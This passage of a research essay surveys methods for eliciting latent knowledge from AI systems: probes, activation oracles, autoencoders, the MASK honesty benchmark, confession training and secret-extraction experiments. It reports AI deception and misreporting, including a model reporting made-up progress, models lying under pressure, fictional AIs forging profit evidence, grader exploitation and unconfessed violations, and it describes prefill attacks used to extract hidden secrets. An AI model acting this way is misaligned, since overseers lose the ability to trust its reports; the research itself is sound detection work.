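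### Which attitude?

Even a state with a clear content might not be a belief. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers should try to identify a system's propositional attitudes. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that it is hot outside, and an attitude is a stance towards it, such as believing it, wanting it or merely supposing it. Researchers need to identify the proposition as well as the active concepts, because a system in which "kill" and "humans" are both active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". They also need to identify the attitude, because a system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has war as a goal.

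In the vault example, the predictor evaluates thousands of candidate plans, most of which will never happen. When it represents a photo over the lens, its state is closer to supposition than to a belief that the camera is covered now, since it has predicted that the photo *would* be there if the AI carried out the plan. The system may also represent the proposition that the diamond is safe, as part of an estimate of what the owner would think. A researcher who found both "diamond safe" and "diamond gone" would need to know which the forecast relied on and which the system was attributing to someone else.

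Chalmers also distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment, which a neural network would encode in its activations, from standing ones, which it would encode in its weights. A person's belief that Paris is the capital of France is a standing one, because she holds it even when she is asleep. The information about the photo is active, because the predictor works it out anew for each plan. Chalmers's long-term goal is "thought logging", a running record of all the most relevant attitudes in a system. A complete log would give the owner everything she wants without requiring the system to assert anything.

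Chalmers allows for "generalized" attitudes so that he doesn't have to settle whether AI systems have minds. A thermostat may not believe anything, but it plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 as its goal. We can likewise say that the predictor models the camera as covered. This is enough to state ELK precisely, but it doesn't establish that a reporter is dishonest when it contradicts the model.

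### What a model can put into words

Stich's distinction was about people, but researchers at Anthropic have found a similar division inside language models. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for the representations that a model can talk about. They took the idea of a global workspace from neuroscience. According to that theory, most of the brain's processing happens in specialised systems that people can't report on, and information becomes available for speech and deliberate thought when it enters a shared workspace that many systems can read.

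A language model works through a text in small units called tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each token it holds a list of numbers, the activation, which successive layers update until the last layer yields a prediction of the next token. Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change to the activation at a given layer affects the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. They averaged this over a thousand texts:

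J = average of ∂(final activation at token t′) / ∂(activation at this layer at token t), for t′ at or after t

Multiplying an activation by J and then applying the model's usual step for turning a final activation into words gives a ranked list of the words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. The averaging picks out what the model could say in many contexts, rather than what it is about to say in one. Each word has its own direction in activation space. The researchers use the term "J-space" for combinations of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

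The researchers tested what the J-space does by changing it. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, and "soccer" appeared in the J-space before the model answered. When they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby one, the model answered "Rugby". They then split the model's representations of various concepts into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation, but swapping it brought the new concept into the model's top five answers 59 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for the outside part.

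Directions chosen for their effect on words are likely to affect what a model says, so the results on reasoning are more informative. The model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", and "spider" appears in the J-space before the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" there changes the answer to "6", although neither word is in the prompt or the answer. Across 50 questions of this kind, swaps on Sonnet 4.5 produced the answer that matched the new concept 70 per cent of the time.

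Other tasks were unaffected. After a swap from Spanish to French, the model said a Spanish passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" was in the J-space all along, but the model didn't rely on it to continue the text.

In another test, the model continued a passage with lines of limited width, which requires tracking each line's length. It broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-space, and altering any numbers there did not change the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and altering them changed the answer from "46" to "65".

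While the model was only continuing the text, its information about line length was much like one of Stich's subdoxastic states. The information guided what the model did but wasn't in a form it could report or use in wider reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues compare this to blindsight, in which people with damage to part of their visual field can guess an object's location better than chance while reporting that they see nothing. However, the model could report the information when asked, unlike a blindsight patient or Stich's linguist, who can't retrieve her stored rule just by wondering about it.

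The researchers could also weaken the connection. They placed a concept in the model's activations while it read a prompt, and asked whether it detected an implanted thought. It named the concept 54 per cent of the time. They then switched off the 1 per cent of attention heads (components that carry information from one token to another) that best relayed J-space content. The concept was still implanted, but the model now named it 9 per cent of the time, though its predictions for ordinary text changed at only 5 per cent of positions.

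A model may not mention something even when it is in the J-space. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for news about research at Anthropic and received fabricated results. Words such as "fake" and "injection" filled the J-space, yet the model didn't mention the results and reported made-up progress instead. The information was in a form the model could have put into words, so its silence looks like a failure of candour.

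All this evidence comes from Anthropic's own researchers and covers only a few of Anthropic's own models. Two outside researchers, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), report in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that they had several rounds of discussion with one of the Anthropic researchers while the paper was being written, and that it changed partly in response to their queries. The method finds only concepts that have a single-token name, and it produces a list of words without showing how they fit together. A list containing "diamond" and "gone" wouldn't show whether the model took the diamond to be gone, which is the gap between concepts and propositions that Chalmers describes. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences. They also warn that a harmful behaviour could become automatic enough to bypass the J-space.

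Unlike a language model, the vault's predictor produces video. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that language models may favour representations tied to words because they can only output words, and that a model able to generate images might develop a visual workspace. If so, a video predictor's workspace might be organised around things a camera could show. A photo that perfectly imitates the camera's view is never recognisable as a photo on the screen, so information about it might be among the last to enter the workspace.

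### If belief requires speech and reasoning

If information must be available to speech and general reasoning to count as a belief, a system could sincerely deny its latent knowledge.

People sometimes respond to something without believing that it is there. Suppose an experienced nurse correctly says that a baby on her ward is developing an infection, but can't say how she knows. A researcher goes through her past cases and finds that she reacts to slight mottling of the skin. If he asks whether the baby's skin looked unusual, she says no. She believes that the baby is ill but not that its skin is mottled, even though the mottling guided her, so urging her to be honest won't get him a different answer.

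ELK then asks for more than honesty, because ARC's condition also covers information that the system tracks but cannot report.

This view has an odd consequence for the direct translator. Before the translator is added, the information about the photo affects only the forecast. Afterwards, the system can state the information and use it in at least some further reasoning, because the reporter's answers help determine which plan the search selects. So the translator would help turn latent knowledge into a belief, rather than report a belief the system already had. The researcher does something similar if he tells the nurse about the mottling, because she can then look for it deliberately and point it out to a colleague.

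### If guiding behaviour is enough

On a less demanding view, a representation is a belief if it guides what the system does. The direct translator then reports the system's beliefs and the simulator contradicts them, so it is correct to call only the direct translator honest.

An everyday example also supports this. A woman has lived for years in a house with one rotten stair, and she steps over it every time, even in the dark. When a visitor asks whether the stairs are safe, she says they are. It is natural to reply that she knows they aren't, since she always steps over the rotten one.

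If the woman reacts by saying "Oh, of course, that one's rotten", she had the belief all along and it had slipped her mind. If she is puzzled and says that this is just how she walks, her behavior looks more like a habit that has lasted longer than the belief. The model that could report a line's length when asked resembles the woman who remembers. The model with its relaying heads switched off is harder to place, because it contained the information but still didn't report it when asked.

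Taken literally, the view counts too much as belief. The inner ear tracks the tilt of the head, and people stay upright because it does. If that were enough for belief, somebody who said she had no idea of the angle of her head would be denying something she believed. One could avoid this by also requiring, for instance, that the representation be coherent and guide behaviour across many different tasks. The inner ear would then no longer qualify, but ARC's Bayes net probably still would, because the photo's probability affects so much of what the predictor concludes about the room.

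But ARC wants a method that works however the predictor represents the photo, even if the predictor handles it much as the inner ear handles tilt. In that case, a direct translator would report something that nothing in the system believed. The owner would still hear that the diamond was gone and have just as much reason to reject the plan.

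## Experiments that read knowledge from a model's activations

If someone could read what the predictor represents, the vault's owner would not need it to have beliefs or tell her anything. Researchers have tried this with language models, usually using a probe. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations and outputs a score, such as how likely a statement is to be true. Because this doesn't require the model to cooperate, researchers are looking for legibility rather than honesty or candour.

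A probe can get the right answer by detecting the information that the model uses to track the truth, or by detecting what the model is about to output or what the people who supplied the labels would think. An experiment can separate these explanations only if they predict different scores on some part of the test.

### Contrast-consistent search

A human simulator can fit the labels used in training, so Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find truth without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

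The method starts with a yes-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". The researchers run the model on both texts and record its activations. One text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", which is a large difference but an uninteresting one. To remove it, they subtract from each activation the average for all texts with the same ending. A probe then turns each activation φ(x) into a number between 0 and 1:

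p(x) = σ(θ · φ(x) + b)

Here θ is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training chooses θ and b to minimise the average, over all the questions, of this loss:

[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve this by outputting 0.5 for everything, so the second term penalises uncertain answers. With invented numbers, a probe that assigns 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No" has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. A probe that assigns 0.5 to both has a loss of 0.25, and one that assigns 0.9 to both has a loss of 1.45.

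The CCS loss stays the same if "true" and "false" are swapped throughout, so CCS sorts answers into two groups without showing which group is true. Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy.

CCS averaged 71.2 per cent accuracy on ten sets of questions across five models, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers, corrected for bias towards particular answers. A probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7 per cent. CCS probes also worked on subjects they had not been trained on. One trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8 per cent across the datasets, which suggests that the models represent something related to truth in a similar way across tasks.

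Burns and colleagues also tried to make the models answer wrongly by starting the prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. This suggests that UnifiedQA's activations still contained information about the right answers when its outputs were wrong. But a footnote reports that correctly answered questions had much the same effect, so the model may have done worse because the prompt was unfamiliar rather than because it was copying mistakes. Burns and colleagues did not test CCS on a model that was lying, as they knew of no suitable set-up at the time.

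### What else satisfies the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss does not pick out knowledge. Take any property h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest. Let the probe output h for the "Yes" version of a question and 1 − h for the "No" version. The loss is then

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min{h, 1 − h}² = 0

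which is the lowest possible value.

In the special case where h is 1 whenever a person would answer "Yes", the probe is a human simulator, and it has zero loss even on questions that everybody gets wrong. Training without labels, as CCS does, therefore doesn't rule out a human simulator.

The theorem shows that such probes can exist, but not that training will find them, and a probe as simple as the one in CCS can compute only some properties. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. They asked whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS had worked well without the added word, but with it, accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the probes had learned to separate "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

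A second experiment came closer to the human simulator. The prompt included an opinion, also chosen at random, from a character called Alice, and the probes learned to predict her opinion instead of the tone of the review. In a third experiment, Alice gave correct answers about the topic of a text except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. Although the prompt did not include her opinion on the final text, almost half of the CCS probes predicted the wrong answer she would have given about companies.

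These results don't prove that the probes had found a representation of Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that in the second experiment, a probe could succeed by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt. Either way, the probe had not found what the model represented about the review.

Researchers might add further requirements, such as consistency across "and" and "or" as well as "not". Farquhar and colleagues doubt that this would help much, because a person's opinions can be consistent too. Burns had suggested that a model might contain only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own view. Farquhar and colleagues expect many such features, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what various political groups, cultures and famous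 people believe.

The follow-up paper *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that the subtraction step removes the most prominent difference between the paired texts, their endings, but that the next most prominent difference may be something other than knowledge.

Supervised probes worked well in all of these experiments because the researchers had correct labels. Farquhar and colleagues do not think such probes solve the problem. Labels record what people know, or what they think the model knows, and nobody has a well-defined procedure for establishing what the model itself knows.

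### Quirky models

A probe trained on labeled examples might still work on cases where no labels are available. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, using models they had trained to make systematic errors when the prompt contained the name "Bob" and to answer correctly when it contained "Alice". In the addition task, for example, the error was to add one to the first digit of the sum, so with "Bob" in the prompt the model accepted 32 + 45 = 87 and rejected 32 + 45 = 77.

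The researchers combined 12 datasets, on subjects including arithmetic, geography and the tone of reviews, with eight base models to make 96 quirky models. They trained probes only on prompts containing "Alice" and applied them to prompts containing "Bob". A probe could either keep giving the true answer or switch to Bob's answer along with the model.

The probes usually continued to give the true answer in the network's middle layers. Mallen and colleagues measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. The best method recovered 89 per cent of the gap between the AUROC for Bob's answers and that for Alice's.

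The harder test trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's. In arithmetic, "hard" meant larger numbers. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.79, recovering about 75 per cent of the gap between the floor of 0.53 and the ceiling of 0.87. CCS recovered 54 per cent when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15 per cent when trained, as its designers intended, on all the questions.

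Probes on later layers were less reliable, and some of them followed the model's output instead of the truth. Those layers still contained the truth, because a probe trained on correct labels for Bob's prompts could read it from the final layer almost as well as from Alice's. But a probe trained only on Alice's prompts cannot distinguish what is true from what the model is about to output, because the two coincide for Alice. Mallen and colleagues recommend using the earliest layer where the probe performs nearly as well as it does at any layer. A developer can find that layer without knowing where the model's output is wrong.

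The results also depended on how the prompts were worded. In Mistral 7B, varying prompt style reduced the average recovery across methods from 63 to 41 per cent, and recovery by CCS from 67 per cent to about zero.

Bob resembles a fallible labeller, but he is easier to rule out than ARC's human simulator. His rule gives wrong answers to easy questions as well as hard ones, so a probe that tracked his opinion would disagree with Alice's labels during training. The human simulator agrees with every training label and makes mistakes only later. The experiment therefore shows that a probe can avoid following the model's output, but not that it would avoid following a person who was right about everything in the training set.

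### What "honest" could mean for a probe

All of these studies score a probe by whether its output is true, but ARC wants a reporter to convey what the predictor represents, including the predictor's mistakes. If a model represents Sydney as the capital of Australia, a probe that picks Canberra is scored as correct even though it misreports what the model represents.

A probe could also be accurate because it computes the answer itself. If the activations encode the digits of 32 and 45, a sufficiently powerful probe could add them and find Bob's mistake even if the model had never computed the right answer. Mallen and colleagues used linear probes, which only take a weighted sum of the activations and have little capacity for arithmetic, so the probes' accuracy is better evidence that the model had already represented the answer. The more complicated kind of translation that ARC worries about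 would need a more powerful probe, whose accuracy would be weaker evidence.

Calling a linear probe "honest" seems to add nothing to calling it accurate about the world or faithful to the model. A probe makes no assertions and has no beliefs that its output could contradict, so someone who calls it honest presumably means one of those two things.

Some of the quirky datasets show how easy it is to use words like "untruthful" loosely, even about the model itself. Several prompts ask whether *Bob thinks* that a city is a capital. Read literally, the model's "Yes" correctly reports Bob's opinion, much as a human simulator's answers would be correct if it prefaced them with "A person would think". Mallen and colleagues call the output untruthful because it doesn't match the facts about the city. The probe is useful either way, since someone who wants to know about the city can read the answer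 from it without deciding whether the model misled anyone.

### A vault written in code

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) contains the closest laboratory version of ARC's thought experiment. One of its four datasets consists of short computer programs in which a vault is a list containing a "Diamond" object. A protector and a robber each take some actions, which may remove the diamond, add decoys or replace parts of the program. Three measurements then check how shiny the vault's shiniest item is, how hard its hardest item is, and whether a printed description of the contents includes the word "Diamond".

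Measurements can be faked. In one example, the protector has added a rock as hard as a diamond and altered the vault so that it always reports the right shine and description. When the robber takes the diamond, all three measurements (hardness, shine and description) still come out positive. Roger and colleagues call this a fake positive. In a real positive, the measurements are positive and the diamond is there.

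The researchers train a language model to predict the measurements, as ARC's predictor forecasts the video, and then try to turn it into a detector that distinguishes real positives from fake ones. They have a trusted set of simple programs, in which the measurements are always right, and a larger untrusted set, in which some measurements are wrong but aren't labeled as wrong. In the diamond dataset, a tenth of the untrusted training examples are fake positives.

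The trusted set leaves the same ambiguity as ARC's training data. A detector that checks for the diamond fits every trusted example, and so does one that checks whether all three measurements will be positive. The second corresponds to the human simulator, with sensors in place of a person. It fails the test because it cannot distinguish fake positives from real ones. In this respect, the benchmark is harder than the quirky models.

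Roger and colleagues tried several ways of favouring the right detector. One trains a probe to recognise failed tampering, which has probably occurred when two measurements are positive and the third is negative. The researchers hope that the probe will also respond to tampering that succeeds. Another method removes from the activations the direction that best separates positive from negative measurements, then trains a probe on the trusted set using the remaining information.

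On the diamond programs, four techniques beat the simple baselines, but the paper reports their performance inconsistently. They fall well short of a probe trained on correct labels in the main text but come close to it in a summary table. On a second dataset, where the model had to judge from a function's code and some test cases whether the function was correct, no technique closed much of the gap between the baselines and the probe trained on correct labels.

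A third dataset contains stories about an AI that has a profit target and may either earn the money or forge evidence of it for an auditor. The probe for botched tampering did best on this dataset but was far from perfect. Some probes trained on the trusted set did worse than guessing, so they tended to rank forged profits above real ones. The labels are GPT-4's opinions on whether each fictional AI would really make its target, so a perfect score would show that a detector agrees with GPT-4.

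Searching for botched tampering requires some attempts to fail visibly. The vault's planner might produce such failures early in training, when its plans are still crude. Once it can reliably find plans that fool every sensor at once, the visible failures stop, and the probe has to extrapolate from crude attempts to sophisticated ones.

### Activation Oracles

Each probe answers only one question, while ARC's reporter takes any question in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) built something much closer to ARC's reporter. An Activation Oracle is a language model that receives another model's activations as part of its prompt, along with a question such as "Is this statement true?", and answers in words.

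The oracle starts as a copy of the model whose activations it will read. Its prompt contains placeholder symbols, and after the second layer the researchers add an activation v from the other model to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, so the formula rescales v to the size of h before adding it.

The researchers trained the oracle on about a million examples of three kinds. In some, it answered questions about instructions that the other model had received, such as to talk like a pirate. In others, it answered yes-no questions about a text. In the rest, it predicted the words just before or after the point where the activations came from. The researchers could get the right answer to every example from the text.

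They then tested the Activation Oracles on information that was not in the text. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, had earlier trained a model to play Taboo, in which it gives hints about a secret word without saying it. On 20 Taboo models, the oracle named the secret word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method of reading activations. On models that followed hidden instructions while refusing to reveal them, the oracle scored 59 per cent and the best earlier method 52 per cent.

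Another test used models trained on the biographies of 100 fictional people. The oracle received activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name, and had to give a detail such as that person's favourite food. Oracles for three open models were right about 14 per cent of the time, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35 per cent of the time. When asked directly, the open models were right over 80 per cent of the time, so their oracles recovered only a small part of the information these models could give.

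In these tests, the target model had learned the secret and could act on it, so a correct answer is evidence about the model as well as about the world. The auditor also had an advantage, because the oracle began as a copy of the model from before it learned the secret. Someone auditing a finished system may have no such copy.

### Guessing from the text

An oracle can also succeed by using the activations only to reconstruct the text that the other model was processing, and then answering as any reader of that text might. Researchers call this text inversion. In the vault example, such an oracle would be a human simulator, because it would recover the plan and the video from the predictor's activations and conclude, as the owner would, that the diamond was safe.

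*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that text inversion explains many of the apparent successes. On the study's safety tasks, the oracles' answers were often too vague to be wrong, and when the researchers pressed for specifics, the oracles confidently made up details. Karvonen and colleagues had already warned that their oracles often guess because training did not teach them to express uncertainty.

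*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) partly defends the method. On one test for sycophancy, the original oracle was right only half the time, no better than chance, but it tended to answer "No" to everything. When the researchers compared how strongly it leaned towards "Yes" in different cases, the AUROC was 0.83, so it had picked up a good deal of information that its one-word answers didn't show.

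They also changed the training questions to discourage text inversion. A separate language model split a passage of the target model's written reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the first part's text but plausibly answerable from the activations there. With this and other changes, the oracle's score on a new set of tests rose from 0.244 to 0.435, on a scale where 0 is chance.

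This makes it harder for the oracle to succeed by reading the text, but it also trains the oracle to predict whatever the target model goes on to write. If the target model represented the photo over the lens but wrote that the diamond was safe, the training would reward the oracle for predicting "safe".

Asking the same question several times and keeping only consistent answers helps filter out random guesses. On the Taboo task, Bauer and colleagues' oracle named the right word 46.6 per cent of the time. At least eight of ten answers agreed in only 19.4 per cent of cases, but in those cases the oracle was right 94.3 per cent of the time. This filter would not remove a human simulator's errors, which are the same every time.

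### The reporter problem, one level up

Unlike a linear probe, an oracle is a language model with knowledge of its own. It can misread the activations, fill gaps by guessing from what usually happens, or give an answer that differs from what it internally represents about them. ARC's question about the reporter, whether it translates the model's knowledge or simulates a person, therefore also applies to the oracle. Researchers could train a second oracle to read the first, but the same question would apply to the second.

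*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a persona within the model to report on the model's states, instead of using an outside reader. The persona may have better access to what the model represents, but it still answers in sentences that somebody has to check.

Oracles can still be useful despite the regress. Mallen and colleagues argue that a way of reading knowledge can help even if it is no more accurate than the model's answers or human judgment, provided that it makes different mistakes. If the reporter outputs "safe" and an oracle outputs "tampering", the owner has a reason to investigate. The oracle doesn't help her if it and the reporter have both learned to imitate the same person.

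### Explanations that must rebuild the activation

Training an oracle on questions and answers requires researchers to know what an activation encodes, which limits them to cases they already understand. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replace the answers with a reconstruction test. One language model, the verbalizer, describes an activation h in words. A second, the reconstructor, sees only the description z and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average squared distance between the two:

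Loss = average of ‖h − reconstruction from z‖²

Anthropic, where the researchers work, explains in its summary that this is because nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so a description can't be checked directly. Instead, a description counts as good if the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from it. After training, the rebuilt activations accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the originals.

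ARC's objection to similar contest entries still applies, because the verbalizer could write in a code that only the reconstructor can decode. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the loss does not require a description to be readable or even related in meaning to the activation. They first train both models on ordinary summaries of text and penalise the verbalizer for drifting from normal language, and find that the descriptions stay readable. Information about the tampering might also fall within the 20 to 40 per cent of the variation that the reconstruction misses.

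The descriptions also contain made-up details. Given a text about a historical dynasty, the verbalizer may name a king whom the text never mentions. The researchers consider the general theme more reliable than the details, and they put more trust in claims that the verbalizer repeats at several neighbouring points in the text.

They used the method to look for cases where Claude Opus 4.6 represented a conversation as a test without saying so. They had no direct access to what the model believed, so they checked whether the descriptions mentioned testing more often in evaluations than in real conversations, and less often when they made an evaluation more realistic. They found both patterns. But a person reading the same conversations might show the same patterns, because artificial conversations look artificial. A verbalizer could therefore pass this check by reconstructing the text and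 inferring from it that the conversation was a test, without detecting any suspicion in the model.

Changing the activation gives stronger evidence. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of its activations at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. The model then usually stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and its most common endings became "mouse" and "house". The intervention worked only about half the time.

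The equivalent in the vault would be to take a description that includes a photo over the lens, edit it so that the lens is clear, and check whether the predicted video then shows an empty pedestal. A human simulator would already describe the lens as clear, so there would be nothing to edit.

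## Experiments that test whether a model says what it believes

Some experiments test a model's own answers, which probes and oracles bypass. Researchers establish what the model believes, put it in a situation that favours a different answer, and check whether its answer changes. This tests honesty in the ordinary sense, and anyone who can talk to the model can do it.

### The MASK benchmark

Many tests meant to measure honesty measure accuracy instead. A model that knows more facts answers more questions correctly, so it looks more honest, even if it would contradict its own beliefs whenever it was given a reason to. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) designed the MASK benchmark (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) to score honesty and accuracy separately.

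Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a proposition that the researchers can check, such as whether Joe Biden kept a campaign promise to cancel $10,000 of student debt per person. The researchers ask the model about the proposition in separate conversations. In one, they apply pressure. For the Biden example, the prompt makes the model a staffer on his re-election campaign, and a voter on the phone asks about the promise. In the other conversations, they ask neutrally three times. For yes-no propositions, they add two indirect questions to see whether the model's other answers fit. If the neutral answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief about the proposition.

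A second language model then reads every answer and notes what it implies about the proposition. A vague reply such as "some people say" doesn't count as taking a position. This gives a statement S, made under pressure, and a belief B, which a program compares with each other and with the truth T:

Lie: S ≠ B

Inaccuracy: B ≠ T

The honesty score is 1 minus the share of examples in which the model lies. A model playing a staffer lies if it tells the voter that Biden kept the promise but says otherwise when asked neutrally. If it gives the same wrong answer both times, it is honest but mistaken. Ren and colleagues' definition of lying also requires an intention to be believed, which they build into the scenarios but don't check for. When they labelled 150 examples by hand, their verdicts matched the automatic ones 86.4 per cent of the time.

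The study tested 30 models, all from early 2025 or before. Grok 2 lied in 63 per cent of examples, GPT-4o in 44.5 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6 per cent. No model was explicitly honest in more than 46 per cent, because models often evaded the question. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. The scoring may explain part of the negative correlation, because it counts an answer as a lie only if the model has a consistent belief, and larger models more often answered neutral prompts consistently.

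MASK tests whether a model lies but doesn't measure how candid it is. Ren and colleagues deliberately left out lies of omission. Evasion doesn't lower the honesty score, so a model that dodged every question would get a perfect score.

Few developers of newer frontier models have reported MASK scores, according to *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, which previews a project to fill that gap. The closest thing to an update is *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), which also used neutral and pressured questions to test eight families of models in 12 settings, some of them from MASK. Larger models generally lied less, but the larger of two open models from OpenAI lied in 41.7 per cent of cases and the smaller in 25.6 per cent. These figures depend heavily on how researchers label lies. When the researchers had GPT-5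 review their labels, about a quarter changed.

### A human simulator would pass

Suppose the vault's owner gives her reporter a test like MASK when the pedestal is empty and a photo of the diamond covers the lens. She asks neutrally whether the diamond is there, and a human simulator answers "yes". She asks again, adding that her insurance will lapse if the answer is no, and it still answers "yes". Under the test, the reporter is honest because its second answer matches the "belief" it gave in the first. If she later finds the pedestal empty, the wrong answer counts as ignorance, even though the predictor represented the photo all along.

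Ren and colleagues define a model's belief as the answer it gives when nothing is pressing it to lie, provided that it answers related questions consistently. This works well for catching a model that changes its answer under pressure, but it can't detect knowledge that never reaches the model's answers. Asking more neutral questions wouldn't help, because a model could answer them from a person's picture of the vault, which can be perfectly consistent.

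One of MASK's six types of example has no belief question. The prompt supplies the facts and encourages the model to misreport them, as *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains. The knowledge the model is supposed to report is therefore already written in English in the prompt.

### Training models to confess

MASK measures dishonesty but is not designed to reduce it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train a version of GPT-5 Thinking to admit its failures. After its main answer, the model produces a confession that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it complied with each one, and notes anything the model was unsure about. The format calls for candour as well as honesty, because the model has to bring up its failures itself.

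The two outputs earn separate rewards. The reward for the main answer depends on qualities such as correctness, style and helpfulness. A separate model grades the confession only on whether it is complete and accurate, and that grade never affects the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated on a task can therefore keep the reward for its answer and earn another for admitting that it cheated.

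In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model writes a number in brackets after each sentence, as if it had counted the words. The first sentence is labeled 12 but has 11 words. In its confession, the model reports that it tried to alternate the lengths and failed.

On tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4 per cent of cases. Going by OpenAI's wording, this is a share of all cases, not just of violations. If, hypothetically, the model had broken its instructions in 20 per cent of cases, it would have left 22 per cent of its violations unconfessed.

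OpenAI also trained both the main answers and the confessions with a weak grader that the model could fool. The main answers increasingly exploited the grader, so their measured quality rose while their real quality fell. Surprisingly, the confessions became more accurate, even though the same weak model graded them. OpenAI's explanation is that a true account backed by evidence is usually easier to produce than a consistent false one.

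ARC considered a similar hope, that training might produce the direct translator because honesty takes less work, and its objection also applies to confessions. If the grader can't detect a violation, a confession that lists only what the grader would find may receive as much reward as a complete one. OpenAI calls its explanation a key assumption and presents the method as a proof of concept.

Almost all the missing confessions came from cases where the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise that it had made a mistake. OpenAI treats these as honest confusion. That is reassuring if the worry is deliberate deception, but for ELK it matters why the model didn't realise. Either nothing in the model represented the mistake, or something did and the information never reached the part that writes confessions. Researchers would have to examine the model's internals to tell which.

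### Asking and reading on the same secrets

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) compared questioning models with examining their internals, using the same models for both. They trained three kinds of model to use a secret while denying that they had one. The first plays Taboo with a secret word such as "gold". The second receives an instruction in Base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters and digits, and obeys it, for example by replying in Polish, but won't reveal what the instruction is. The third gives advice suited to a woman (or, in another version, a man) but denies knowing the user's gender.

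A smaller language model acted as auditor, guessing the secret from a conversation and the output of one technique. Two of the techniques read activations. The logit lens converts an activation partway through the network into the highest-scoring words at that point. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into components that researchers can describe or match to words.

The models denied having secrets when asked directly, so the researchers had to question them indirectly. In a prefill attack, the researchers write the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues from there. Another technique makes the model write the user's next message, on the theory that training taught it to keep secrets only when writing as the assistant.

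These two tricks worked best. With them, the auditor succeeded over 90 per cent of the time on the coded instruction and on gender when users demanded the secret outright. Reading activations also helped, but less. Nearly every method failed on Taboo, where training had strongly suppressed the English word itself, though asking for the word in another language helped.

Reading the model's activations worked better when the model had to use its secret to answer ordinary questions. When asked for the secret directly, a model can refuse without the secret appearing in its activations. The vault would be a favourable case for this method, because the predictor has to represent the photo each time it forecasts the video.

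Cywiński and colleagues also report that an earlier draft overstated how well secrets could be read from a model's activations. They had trained the Taboo and gender models on little besides the secrets, which left an unnaturally strong trace in the activations. For the final version, they added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data.

A successful prefill attack uses a model's speech to reveal what it knows, but it is a stretch to call the result honest. Someone else wrote "My secret is:", and the model supplied the most likely next word. Similarly, a person who says a name in their sleep reveals something without telling it to anyone.

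### Honesty training, prompting and lie detection

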